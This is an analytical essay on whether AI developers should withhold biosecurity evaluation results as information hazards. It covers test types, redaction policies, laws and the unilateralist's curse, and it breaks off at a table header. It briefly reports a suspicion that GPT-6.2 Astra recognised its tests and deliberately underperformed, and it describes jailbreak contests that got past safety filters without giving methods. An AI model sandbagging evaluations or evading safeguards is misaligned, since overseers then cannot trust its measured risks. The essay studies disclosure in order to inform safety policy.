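# Information hazards as a reason for withholding AI biosecurity test results

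## Tests of AI models for biological misuse, and what an information hazard is

AI developers test their most capable models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. They describe the results in a model report, which they publish with the model and which most companies call a system card or model card. One reason they give for leaving out part of the results is that it could help an attacker. This is an information hazard, a risk that spreading true information will enable someone to do harm.

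People who accept information hazards as a reason for withholding test results want developers to keep dangerous detail private, even if that makes them less open. Critics answer that outsiders cannot check a company's safety claims without the detail, and that much of it looks harmless. Others want developers to share the full results confidentially with vetted outsiders. Each position is stronger for some parts of a test than for others, so it helps to know first what the tests are and what they produce.

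### Why developers test, and how they rate their latest models

OpenAI, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), described two groups that might misuse a model: people with minimal expertise who want to recreate a known biological threat, and highly skilled actors who want help with a weapon. The company said that laboratories and sensitive materials are still hard to access, but that waiting for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be was not acceptable. According to Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, a group of ChatGPT users asked about biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of the requests, but some users got step-by-step answers before the company suspended their accounts.

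Developers also use the results to decide how tightly to restrict a model. Anthropic's tests indicated that Claude Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. The company launched the model with filters broad enough to catch some everyday health questions, and later loosened them.

OpenAI grades its models on a scale where Critical is the top level and High is the one below. A model rated High in biology could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", according to wording preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company web pages. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both High for biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI is beginning to prepare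 for crossing the Critical threshold in biology, according to the model report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Under Anthropic's thresholds, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same result "with some uncertainty" for Mythos 5.1 in September (*System Card*, 2026), and again for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the November decision but wanted to know what higher number would have reversed it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the general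 public gets the same model under the name Fable, with stronger biology safeguards, and biomedical researchers can apply for Mythos.

Some developers have only recently reported such tests. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight companies for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, and knew of no published information on biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

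### Three kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A harmless example is ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, in which a model has to find errors planted in public laboratory protocols. A program grades the answers, so a developer can run the same test on every new model and compare the results. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They doubted that ProtocolQA measures much that matters for weapons, since a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. More generally, they found a low score reassuring but a high one ambiguous, because real laboratory work is messier than any question set.

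In red-teaming, experts probe the model freely and try to get harmful help from it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's account of one such exercise, which is a safe example because it contains no biology. OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its guard rails. They tried to elicit sensitive ideas with short, open-ended prompts, as a person without special knowledge might at the start of a search. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI published their overall verdict that the model is weak at producing such ideas and struggles to combine known concepts into anything creative or new. Two other experts might have judged differently, since there is no scoring rule.

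An uplift trial compares people who work with a model against people who work without it, usually with ordinary internet access. In a 2024 trial of its model GPT-4o, OpenAI assigned experts and novices at random to the different conditions. Random assignment makes it likely that any difference in the results comes from the model and not from who happened to use it. The company has since invested in wet-lab trials, in which novices attempt harmless proxy tasks with real laboratory equipment. Developers can express the result as a ratio:

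uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported a baseline score of 25% for people with only internet access, and a threshold for significant additional risk of five times the baseline. Ho and Berg noticed that this would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores.

### What a test produces

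Eight things can come out of these tests, and a developer can publish or withhold each of them separately:

- the questions and answers, with the grading rubric where people or models answered in free text
- the threat model: who might misuse the model, for what and by which steps
- elicitation details, meaning the prompts, tools and tuning that testers used to bring out the most the model can do, and whether they switched its safeguards off
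- scores
- human comparison scores, from experts or novices on the same task
- thresholds, the results at which the developer treats a capability as present
- weaknesses that testers found in the safeguards
- the final risk judgement

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, ask developers for information on most of these.

The items depend on one another. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives an example in OpenAI's figures for GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same weights (the learned parameters) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less often. On a test of risky biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. OpenAI's indicative threshold for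 High on this test is 80%, so the plain score of GPT-Rosalind-6 falls just short. Because a model may refuse questions it could answer, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, and this came to 85.0%, above the threshold. Someone who saw only the 78.3% score, without the rule for refusals, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how OpenAI rates the model.

The tools a model can use also affect its score, though less in this instance. On the same day, OpenAI corrected one of GPT-6 Astra's scores from 61.6% to 59.2%, because SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, had run the test with web search for that model but not for the comparison models.

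A model's percentage score is hard to interpret without human scores for comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard troubleshooting questions, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, so a model that scores 40% has done very well. In April 2026 SecureBio reported that a pre-release model exceeded all expert human scores on its question sets. Without a human comparison group, developers may fall back on estimates, which are weaker evidence. In an expert exercise with Mythos 5.2, part of which concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), graders guessed that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

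Test results on a model's safeguards can be reported in more or less detail. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models, and answered 99% of the safe ones correctly. A more detailed account would include the high-risk prompts it did not refuse.

Developers must use judgement to turn test results into a final risk rating. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's own biological tests showed little progress over GPT-6 Astra, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found some gains and some losses. thezvi suspected that the model had recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. Sequitur's test, a simulated laboratory project on three benign organisms, did not yet have a threshold. OpenAI had to weigh these conflicting results before rating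 the model High.

### Bostrom's definition, and which results could be hazardous

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom did not try to weigh the harms against the benefits of knowledge, so calling something an information hazard in his sense does not mean that anyone should keep it secret.

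Bostrom classified information hazards by how the information can lead to harm, and three of his types matter for test results. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable developer may be able to work out the rest just from the idea that fission could power a bomb, or from a demonstration that such a bomb is possible. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. An attacker has to find the good options among countless others, so publicity that singles out a few of them shortens the search.

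Bostrom was not writing about AI tests. If one applies his definitions to the eight products, the worst plausible case for each looks roughly like this:

| Test product | Possible hazard | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Data | Specialists may have written down practical knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere |
| Threat model | Idea, attention | It points to the routes that experts find most plausible |
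| Elicitation details | Data | The same prompts and tools could get more out of the model for an attacker |
| Scores | Attention | A high score on a narrow task indicates where the model is worth consulting |
| Human comparison scores | Attention | They mark the tasks on which the model beats trained people |
| Thresholds | Attention; idea if very specific | A narrow threshold identifies a capability that the developer fears |
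| Weaknesses in safeguards | Data, idea | A working bypass is usable until the developer closes it, and the approach may work on other models |
| Final risk judgement | Attention | It advertises that a model could help |

The type of product is a weaker guide to the hazard than the table might suggest. An attacker would learn nothing new from the answer key to ProtocolQA, since the correct protocols are public. An attacker could learn more from an answer key to the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions were written so that nobody could find them on the internet. OpenAI kept the findings of its two pandemic experts private on the grounds that publication could draw attention to harmful biological insights, which closely matches Bostrom's description of an attention hazard. But the experts were looking for non-public information, so some of their findings could also have been idea or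 data hazards.

Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A visible gap in a model report could have that effect, at least if its position shows what kind of information is missing.

### Other reasons for secrecy

Developers have further reasons to keep test results back, and from the outside they can all produce the same blank space.

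Bostrom's typology of information hazards includes an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival obtains a firm's know-how and weakens its position. A trade secret is therefore an information hazard in his wide sense. The argument about biological weapons depends on the narrower sense, in which the information could help someone cause severe harm. A good elicitation method may be both a trade secret and a hazard in this narrower sense, because it helps an attacker and also shows a competitor how to get better performance from a model.

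Another reason to withhold test details is to keep the questions and answers out of training data. If a later model has been trained on them, a high score may reflect memory. This reason applies even when the biology is harmless. OpenAI's Bio-Probe, for example, asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 results that seven academics have not yet shared publicly. Once those results are published, newer models may have been trained on them. But this reason covers only the questions and answers. A developer can publish the number of questions, the scoring method and the model's scores without spoiling the test.

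Laws on classified information and exports of sensitive technology can also forbid a developer from disclosing results it would prefer to publish, as can a contract with the test's supplier. This matters in practice for companies that work with government laboratories, as OpenAI has done with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

The remedy depends on the reason for withholding results. A government reviewer bound to secrecy can usually see a trade secret or a protected test question with little risk. For a real information hazard, each additional reader adds some risk of a leak, and a legal limit may exclude reviewers who lack a clearance. Ho and Berg accepted that fear of information hazards is probably part of the reason for the gaps but doubted that it is the whole reason, since companies had also left out details such as the range of possible scores.

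### Who might read the results

Ho and Berg asked whether the tests are meant for the public, policymakers or the companies themselves. Developers have options between publishing a result in full and withholding it entirely. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body, has proposed reporting tiers in which the level of detail depends on the reader.

Attackers can read anything that is public. Independent scientists see only what the public sees unless a developer gives them more, although they can make more use of it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, for example, is an outside assessment of Anthropic's biological risk judgement for Mythos 5.1. It urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to expand the tests that people run.

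Contracted evaluators get access that ordinary customers don't. For its April 2026 tests, SecureBio had a week with the pre-release model, with the provider's biological content filter disabled. Government institutes have similar access to some models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, as did the private evaluators METR and Frontier Design. A government institute may also be able to handle classified material that a private evaluator cannot.

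Other developers could use the full results to run the same tests on their own models. In 2025, developers rarely ran the same tests as each other, apart from public benchmarks. Ho and Berg could not tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in the bioweapons trial that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4, though they considered the two models about equally capable overall. But other developers are also the readers a company most wants to keep its trade secrets from.

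## What developers withhold, and the grounds they give

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written that some of their findings could help an attacker. Anthropic gave this reason for withholding them in three documents. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse met its own standard. The *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) dealt with sabotage by the models themselves. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. OpenAI gave its reason in the GPT-6.2 model report, in the passage about two pandemic experts that Turner reproduces.

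| Document | Hazard reason | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safeguards report, May 2025 | "information that could enable threat actors" | "proprietary company information" |
| Anthropic, pilot risk report, 2025 | information that "would directly increase risks related to misuse" | commercially sensitive information, unless the public benefit justifies revealing it |
| Anthropic, scaling policy, July 2026 | "information that could be exploited to cause harm" | proprietary information, including trade secrets and technical details of models |
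| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 model report, November 2026, in Turner | "drawing attention to harmful biological insights" | none given for this exercise |

Whenever Anthropic gives its grounds for redaction, it lists danger to the public separately from its commercial interests, but the standard for danger varies. To redact a passage from the pilot report on this ground, Anthropic had to expect that the passage would directly increase the risk of misuse. The 2026 policy requires only that someone could exploit the information. A high score on a narrow task might meet this looser standard, but it would be much harder to argue that publishing the score directly increases the risk. Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum, and the policy requires its reports to include test results.

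The 2026 policy also lets Anthropic redact text to comply with laws and contracts or to protect people's privacy, and the company says its list of reasons is not complete. The policy's introduction gives two examples of sensitive details, training methods and the organisations Anthropic works with, neither of which has much to do with weapons.

In its safeguards report, Anthropic also cites "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement" as a reason for withholding material. Unfinished analyses can mislead readers, but that does not make them information hazards or trade secrets. Anthropic did not withhold all unfinished work, since an appendix to the same report gives preliminary results from an uplift trial in which people used a recently discovered jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards).

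### Marked and unmarked gaps

Anthropic put a single note about redactions at the start of the safeguards report. Readers can tell from it that the internal version has more detail, but not which reason applies to any given passage.

The 2026 policy is stricter for Risk Reports, the assessments of overall risk that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in the public version and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". The redaction rules do not mention system cards, which Anthropic publishes with its models and which contain many of its biological test results. This policy therefore does not require Anthropic to disclose that a system card lacks a grading rubric or a human comparison score.

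Anthropic redacted an entire appendix of its February 2026 Risk Report. The contents list shows it only as "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. The title is redacted too, so readers can't tell from the list whether the missing text concerned biology, computer security or business. This avoids the problem Bostrom described, in which a visible gap tells an adversary what to look for, but it also prevents everyone else from judging whether Anthropic had a good reason for the redaction.

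Some of the redactions in that report were in a section on a different risk, automated R&D. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much biological information a company withholds.

Anthropic changed its approach to redactions during the year. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the policy changes since the previous report.

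### What Anthropic published and what it kept back

Anthropic published a good deal of evidence in the safeguards report. The company had held a public contest in which people tried to get eight chemical weapons questions past an earlier version of its filters. Of the 339 participants who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Anthropic estimated that those four needed 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each.

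Anthropic also measured how good the resulting answers were. Graders gave points for correct details, and Anthropic reported the average scores on each question for contestants who got past the filters and for models that answered without restrictions. It described the unrestricted scores as "consistently much higher". They were higher on seven of the eight questions, but on the second the contestants averaged 4.8 and the unrestricted models 4.4. Readers can find this exception only because Anthropic published the scores for each question.

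Anthropic itself pointed out another weakness in the comparison. Contestants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, so they had no reason to improve their answers further. The company also warned that the filters in its released products were smaller than those in the contest and might be less robust. Anthropic could publish these important limits on the evidence without explaining how anyone got past the filters.

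Anthropic published one of the chemical weapons questions and described the kinds of detail that earned points. It might have withheld both under a strict reading of "information that could enable threat actors".

Anthropic was more guarded about the jailbreaks testers found in later versions. It wrote in the summary that there were "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that it had fixes for all of them. The summary did not give the number or describe the methods. There is a strong case for withholding a working method, at least until the company has fixed the problem, but the case for withholding the number is weak because an attacker gains very little from knowing whether testers found three jailbreaks or thirty.

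Anthropic published only a summary of its threat model too. It expected that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months, but it was unsure, because such a person might quickly get a plan from the model and carry it out alone. It also admitted that its protection was weaker against attackers who need only a little guidance or who take a different approach from the ones it had studied, which the summary does not name. Outside experts can still question the assumption about sustained help, which determines what the filters have to stop, but they cannot check whether Anthropic overlooked an important route to a weapon without the list of routes it considered.

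In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and Anthropic wrote that a malicious actor could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

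The company had a model search the contractors' messages, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. According to Constantin, 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming.

If these facts had been published while the filters were off, attackers would have known where to apply for work. By August the filters had been on for about four months, so the information was far less useful to them. An information hazard can therefore justify delaying publication of a weakness without justifying permanent secrecy. The argument for eventual publication is weaker for biological knowledge, because a dangerous method still works after a company repairs its filters.

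### Who sees the full text

Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted versions with all staff who have regular clearance. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, also receive the reports. Anthropic points out that employees who have read the full version can object if the public version leaves out too much. These employees depend on the company for their pay, but it has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

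Two hundred people is a lot of readers for information that could help someone build a weapon, but the policy does not provide for a smaller group when a redaction is for public safety. Anthropic may trust its staff that much, or it may leave its most dangerous findings out of Risk Reports.

Outsiders have seen some of the redacted text. METR could see everything Anthropic removed from the pilot report, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review but made no redactions. Neither exercise was a review of biological tests.

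Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of a whole report or particular sections, and Anthropic may keep that review private. Without such a request, heavily redacting the biological sections would not by itself require a review.

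Anthropic has a separate plan for novel chemical and biological weapons. It intends to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, recommend ways to detect and respond to them, and share this material with policymakers. Policymakers can use a specific threat model to improve defences, whereas most of the public can't do much with it.

### OpenAI's reason in the GPT-6.2 report

OpenAI cited information hazards only when withholding evidence from the exercise with the two pandemic experts. This is more informative than a general note at the start of a document because readers know which evidence is missing.

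OpenAI's secrecy is a little puzzling given the experts' published finding that the model was weak at producing creative or novel threats. But the exercise also covered existing threats, and the experts were trying to draw out sensitive information that is not public, so a model that did badly overall could still have produced a few dangerous answers. The experts' own prompts and comments might also be sensitive, even if the model's answers were not. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, or how many answers the experts judged dangerous.

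It is also unclear who outside the testing group, if anyone, read the experts' internal report. In the passage that Turner reproduces, OpenAI did not state whether the people who set the model's final rating had seen the full report. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development.

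As part of its plans for the Critical level in biology, OpenAI is developing "four representative scenarios" to improve its threat models and safeguards, as quoted by thezvi. In that passage, OpenAI neither describes the scenarios nor gives a reason for omitting a description. An information-hazard reason would be easy to defend, since a scenario detailed enough to guide safeguards might also guide an attacker.

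### What the rules allow

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to be open about how they manage severe risks, except where the information would increase risk or is commercially sensitive. They also agreed to share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments, as appropriate. The commitments are voluntary. Each company decides what is appropriate to share and is not required to mark what it leaves out.

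The Seoul text calls for weighing the harm of disclosure against its benefit to society, but the grammar leaves it unclear whether this applies to both exceptions, increased risk and commercial information, or only to commercial information. If it applies to both, a small increase in risk from disclosing biological test results does not automatically justify secrecy. In its pilot report, Anthropic applied the weighing only to commercial information.

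California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

A developer that redacts a document under California's SB 53 must describe and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The requirement to justify redactions is stricter than Anthropic's own policy, under which the company only aims to give a justification. But the redaction clause does not give outside researchers a right to see the full text. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek civil penalties.

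The law also requires only summaries of the assessments, so a developer can leave out test questions, prompts or a detailed threat model without having to mark or justify a redaction.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for more disclosure to a regulator than to the public. Companies that sign its safety chapter send a detailed report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. They publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information from the summary, along with anything that would undermine their safety or security measures. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

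The European wording fits a weakness in a model's filters better than biological knowledge, which may be dangerous whatever filters a company uses. This may not matter much in practice, since a company that has to publish only a summary can leave out the biology anyway. The code does not require signatories to mark what they remove from the public version, so the public may not know about gaps that the AI Office can see.

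## The case for withholding

The companies' policies mention danger to the public in a phrase or two but don't explain how a published test result could lead to an attack. Philosophers and biosecurity researchers have worked out the reasoning in more detail, mostly before AI developers ran such tests. They argue that some information saves an attacker work, that nobody can take it back once it is published, and that an attack could kill a very large number of people.

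### How a result could help an attacker

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to choose a route, find help and get past practical obstacles. A test result could make any of this easier. A detailed threat model shows which routes experts take most seriously. A comparison of models on a narrow task shows which one to ask. An uplift trial could reveal that novices can now complete a step that used to stop them.

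Bostrom noted that the more precisely defenders identify their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. AI developers design their biological tests around the tasks they fear most, so a full set of results would also list those tasks.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compared a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece might be a practical skill that scientists seldom write down. On this view, one good answer about why a laboratory procedure keeps failing could help an attacker more than a hundred textbook facts. They also worried about information that can make up for other things an attacker lacks, such as money or equipment.

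They would, however, count information as high-risk only if it gave someone a significant capacity to do harm beyond what is already widely available. Anthropic left out the range of possible scores in its trial of Claude Opus 4, but that range would not come close to meeting this standard. The standard is also stricter than the one in Anthropic's 2026 policy.

### Irreversibility and the size of the harm

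A developer cannot withdraw a result after publishing it, but can withhold it now and still publish later. Esvelt (2018) warned in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that a single well-meaning scientist is enough to release a hazard permanently.

Waiting also has a drawback, because people are using the model in the meantime. If a developer publishes its full results two years late, outsiders can learn from them but can no longer influence the release.

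Based on the death tolls of natural pandemics, Esvelt thought an engineered one could "grievously harm civilization". When the stakes are this high, Lewis and colleagues usually treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating it could do far more harm than overestimating it. They would also want a stronger reason to publish a finding if its worst case were a global catastrophe rather than a local terrorist attack.

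They also concluded that if uncertainty is so harmful, information that clarifies the hazard is very valuable. AI test results can clarify it, so the principle that gives a developer reason to be careful with them also gives it reason to share them with people who can judge the risk.

Neither article defends blanket secrecy. Esvelt and his colleagues published their work on gene drives, a method of spreading engineered genes through wild populations, after experts from several fields agreed that it would be hard to misuse. Lewis and colleagues warned that secrecy can slow the response to an emergency and make accidents by well-meaning people more likely. Secrecy meant to stop terrorists can also increase the danger from natural outbreaks. Withholding the papers on H5N1 bird flu, for example, could have hindered the monitoring of natural strains.

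Both articles recommend thinking about publication before the work starts. A public dispute over whether scientists should have released a finding draws more attention to it. An AI developer could follow this advice by deciding before each test which results it would publish, and on what conditions. It would then have less opportunity to hide results merely because they were embarrassing.

### The al-Qaeda memo

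The most direct evidence for attention hazards is a letter that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book on biological weapons. He wrote that despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to produce from easily available materials.

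Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion. The seller claimed the computer came from Atif's office. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* quotes the message at length and reports that the two men started a chemical and biological weapons programme the month after it was written, on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

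The article names a November 1997 television appearance by the US defence secretary, William Cohen, as a possible source of the publicity. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of a biological agent, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of him with the bag was allegedly also found in Afghanistan.

George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, gave a different account, in which al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both accounts could be true, since the attack might have interested the group in such weapons generally and the American warnings might then have interested it in biological ones. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had little reason to invent his explanation, although people are often wrong about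 where they got an idea.

The memo is good evidence that public warnings can give a terrorist group an idea, but weaker evidence that they lead to much harm. Al-Qaeda's first recruit for the work, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain the strain he needed. The group abandoned its laboratory when the American-led coalition intervened in October 2001. Even military programmes have struggled with the kind of production that al-Zawahiri had heard was simple, so the warnings may have drawn al-Qaeda into a project it could not finish.

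Cohen's television appearance was also a far more prominent warning than an appendix to a model report. If prominent, simple warnings attract attackers, a developer should worry more about its headline risk rating than about a table of scores that few people will read. In practice, developers publish the rating and withhold some of the detail, which makes more sense for data hazards than for attention hazards.

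Another passage of the memo is more relevant to AI tests. Al-Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed. A model that could do part of a specialist's work would meet the same need, and a detailed test result could show a group in al-Qaeda's position which part the model can do.

In an older case described by Lewis and colleagues, Japan took Western powers' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol as a sign that the weapons were useful, and developed its own. But if even a treaty against a weapon can draw attention to it, a rule against every attention hazard would forbid far too much, so a developer needs some way to tell serious attention hazards from trivial ones.

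### When the information is already public

Publishing these tests could help an attacker even though much of the biology in them is already in journals and textbooks. An attacker who has only the published papers must work out which ones matter, how they fit together and which of several conflicting accounts is right. A set of test questions with a grading rubric written by experts could settle all of this.

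Esvelt gave the example of a team that assembled a harmless relative of a dangerous virus from commercially made DNA. Specialists already knew this was possible, but most other people would not have connected the technical literature with dangerous viruses. News articles then explained the connection in detail.

Esvelt described the wider problem as a tragedy of the commons, in which each citation or link to a public hazard seems nearly harmless, but together they put dangerous details within everyone's reach. He left the citations out of his own paragraph on hazards that anyone can find online, and told readers the omission was deliberate.

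The strength of the "it is already public" reply depends on who the attackers are. If they are few and highly skilled, Lewis and colleagues see little harm in sharing information that is easy to discover, since such people probably know it already and defenders may benefit. If there are many unskilled attackers, a lot of them might not reach even an easy insight alone. OpenAI has described both groups as threats, so the reply could be good for one group and poor for the other.

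AI models complicate the reply because they can select and assemble public facts themselves. An attacker with a capable model and no working safeguards would gain little from a published summary, but if the safeguards hold, the summary could supply the information they block.

The reply also applies only to some products of a test, such as an answer key or a detailed threat model. A plain percentage score contains no biological facts that anyone could assemble, and shows only whether the model did well or badly.

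### The unilateralist's curse

Several people may hold the same dangerous finding, and it takes only one of them to publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which each of several parties can act alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but they make different errors in estimating whether acting would do good. The most optimistic party decides the outcome, so harmful actions happen too often. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

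Suppose that publication would in fact do harm. Let p be the chance that any one party wrongly judges it safe, and N the number of parties. Each party stays silent with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, they all stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one publishes is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten bodies each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing a finding, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty bodies, the chance is about 64%.

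The unilateralist's curse is worst for borderline findings. Bostrom and colleagues modelled each party's estimate as the true value of the action plus a random error. If the true value is below zero by the size of a typical error (one standard deviation), each party has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial. With four parties, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is roughly one half. If the harm is twice as large, that chance is only about 9%, because few people misjudge it so badly.

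Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced it together and published it, because they believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

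The 40% figure is correct only if AI developers' errors are independent, and they probably aren't. Developers read the same papers and consult some of the same experts, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If all ten bodies always made the same mistake, the chance of publication would stay at 5%. The real figure is probably between 5% and 40%.

The unilateralist's curse also requires several parties to hold the same finding. Usually only the developer and its contracted evaluators have the full results for a model, and the evaluators may have agreed to keep them secret. The curse is therefore a bigger worry for a weakness shared by many companies' models, or for a dangerous idea that several testing teams could reach independently.

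As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each party becomes less willing to act alone. For example, a developer could assume that it is the most optimistic party and ask whether publication would still look wise. In one of their models, the estimated benefit a party should require before acting nearly doubles when the number of parties rises from two to four.

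The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one party can block an action. If any of ten people can cut a passage from a model report, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless passage for a dangerous one, a harmless passage will be cut about 40% of the time. A report that needs approval from a company's lawyers and security staff, a test supplier and a government partner could easily lose text this way.

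A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues against the principle of conformity on historical grounds. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that it is "not at all clear" whether universal conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. The post argues that dissidents have often been right, and that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and plain conformity already keep most people from dissenting. It accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but argues that the harms there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.

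The post ends with a request that people who favour inaction argue from specific harms. It is fair to ask this of AI developers, since the formula starts from the assumption that publication would be harmful. The formula supports coordination among people who hold a dangerous finding, but they still need another way to work out which findings are dangerous.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

A shared rule on disclosure could keep the most optimistic company from deciding for everyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed one in March 2025 in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*. The document draws on discussions with experts and reflects the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member companies. Some items may move to another tier depending on the test results.

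| Tier | Who may see it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
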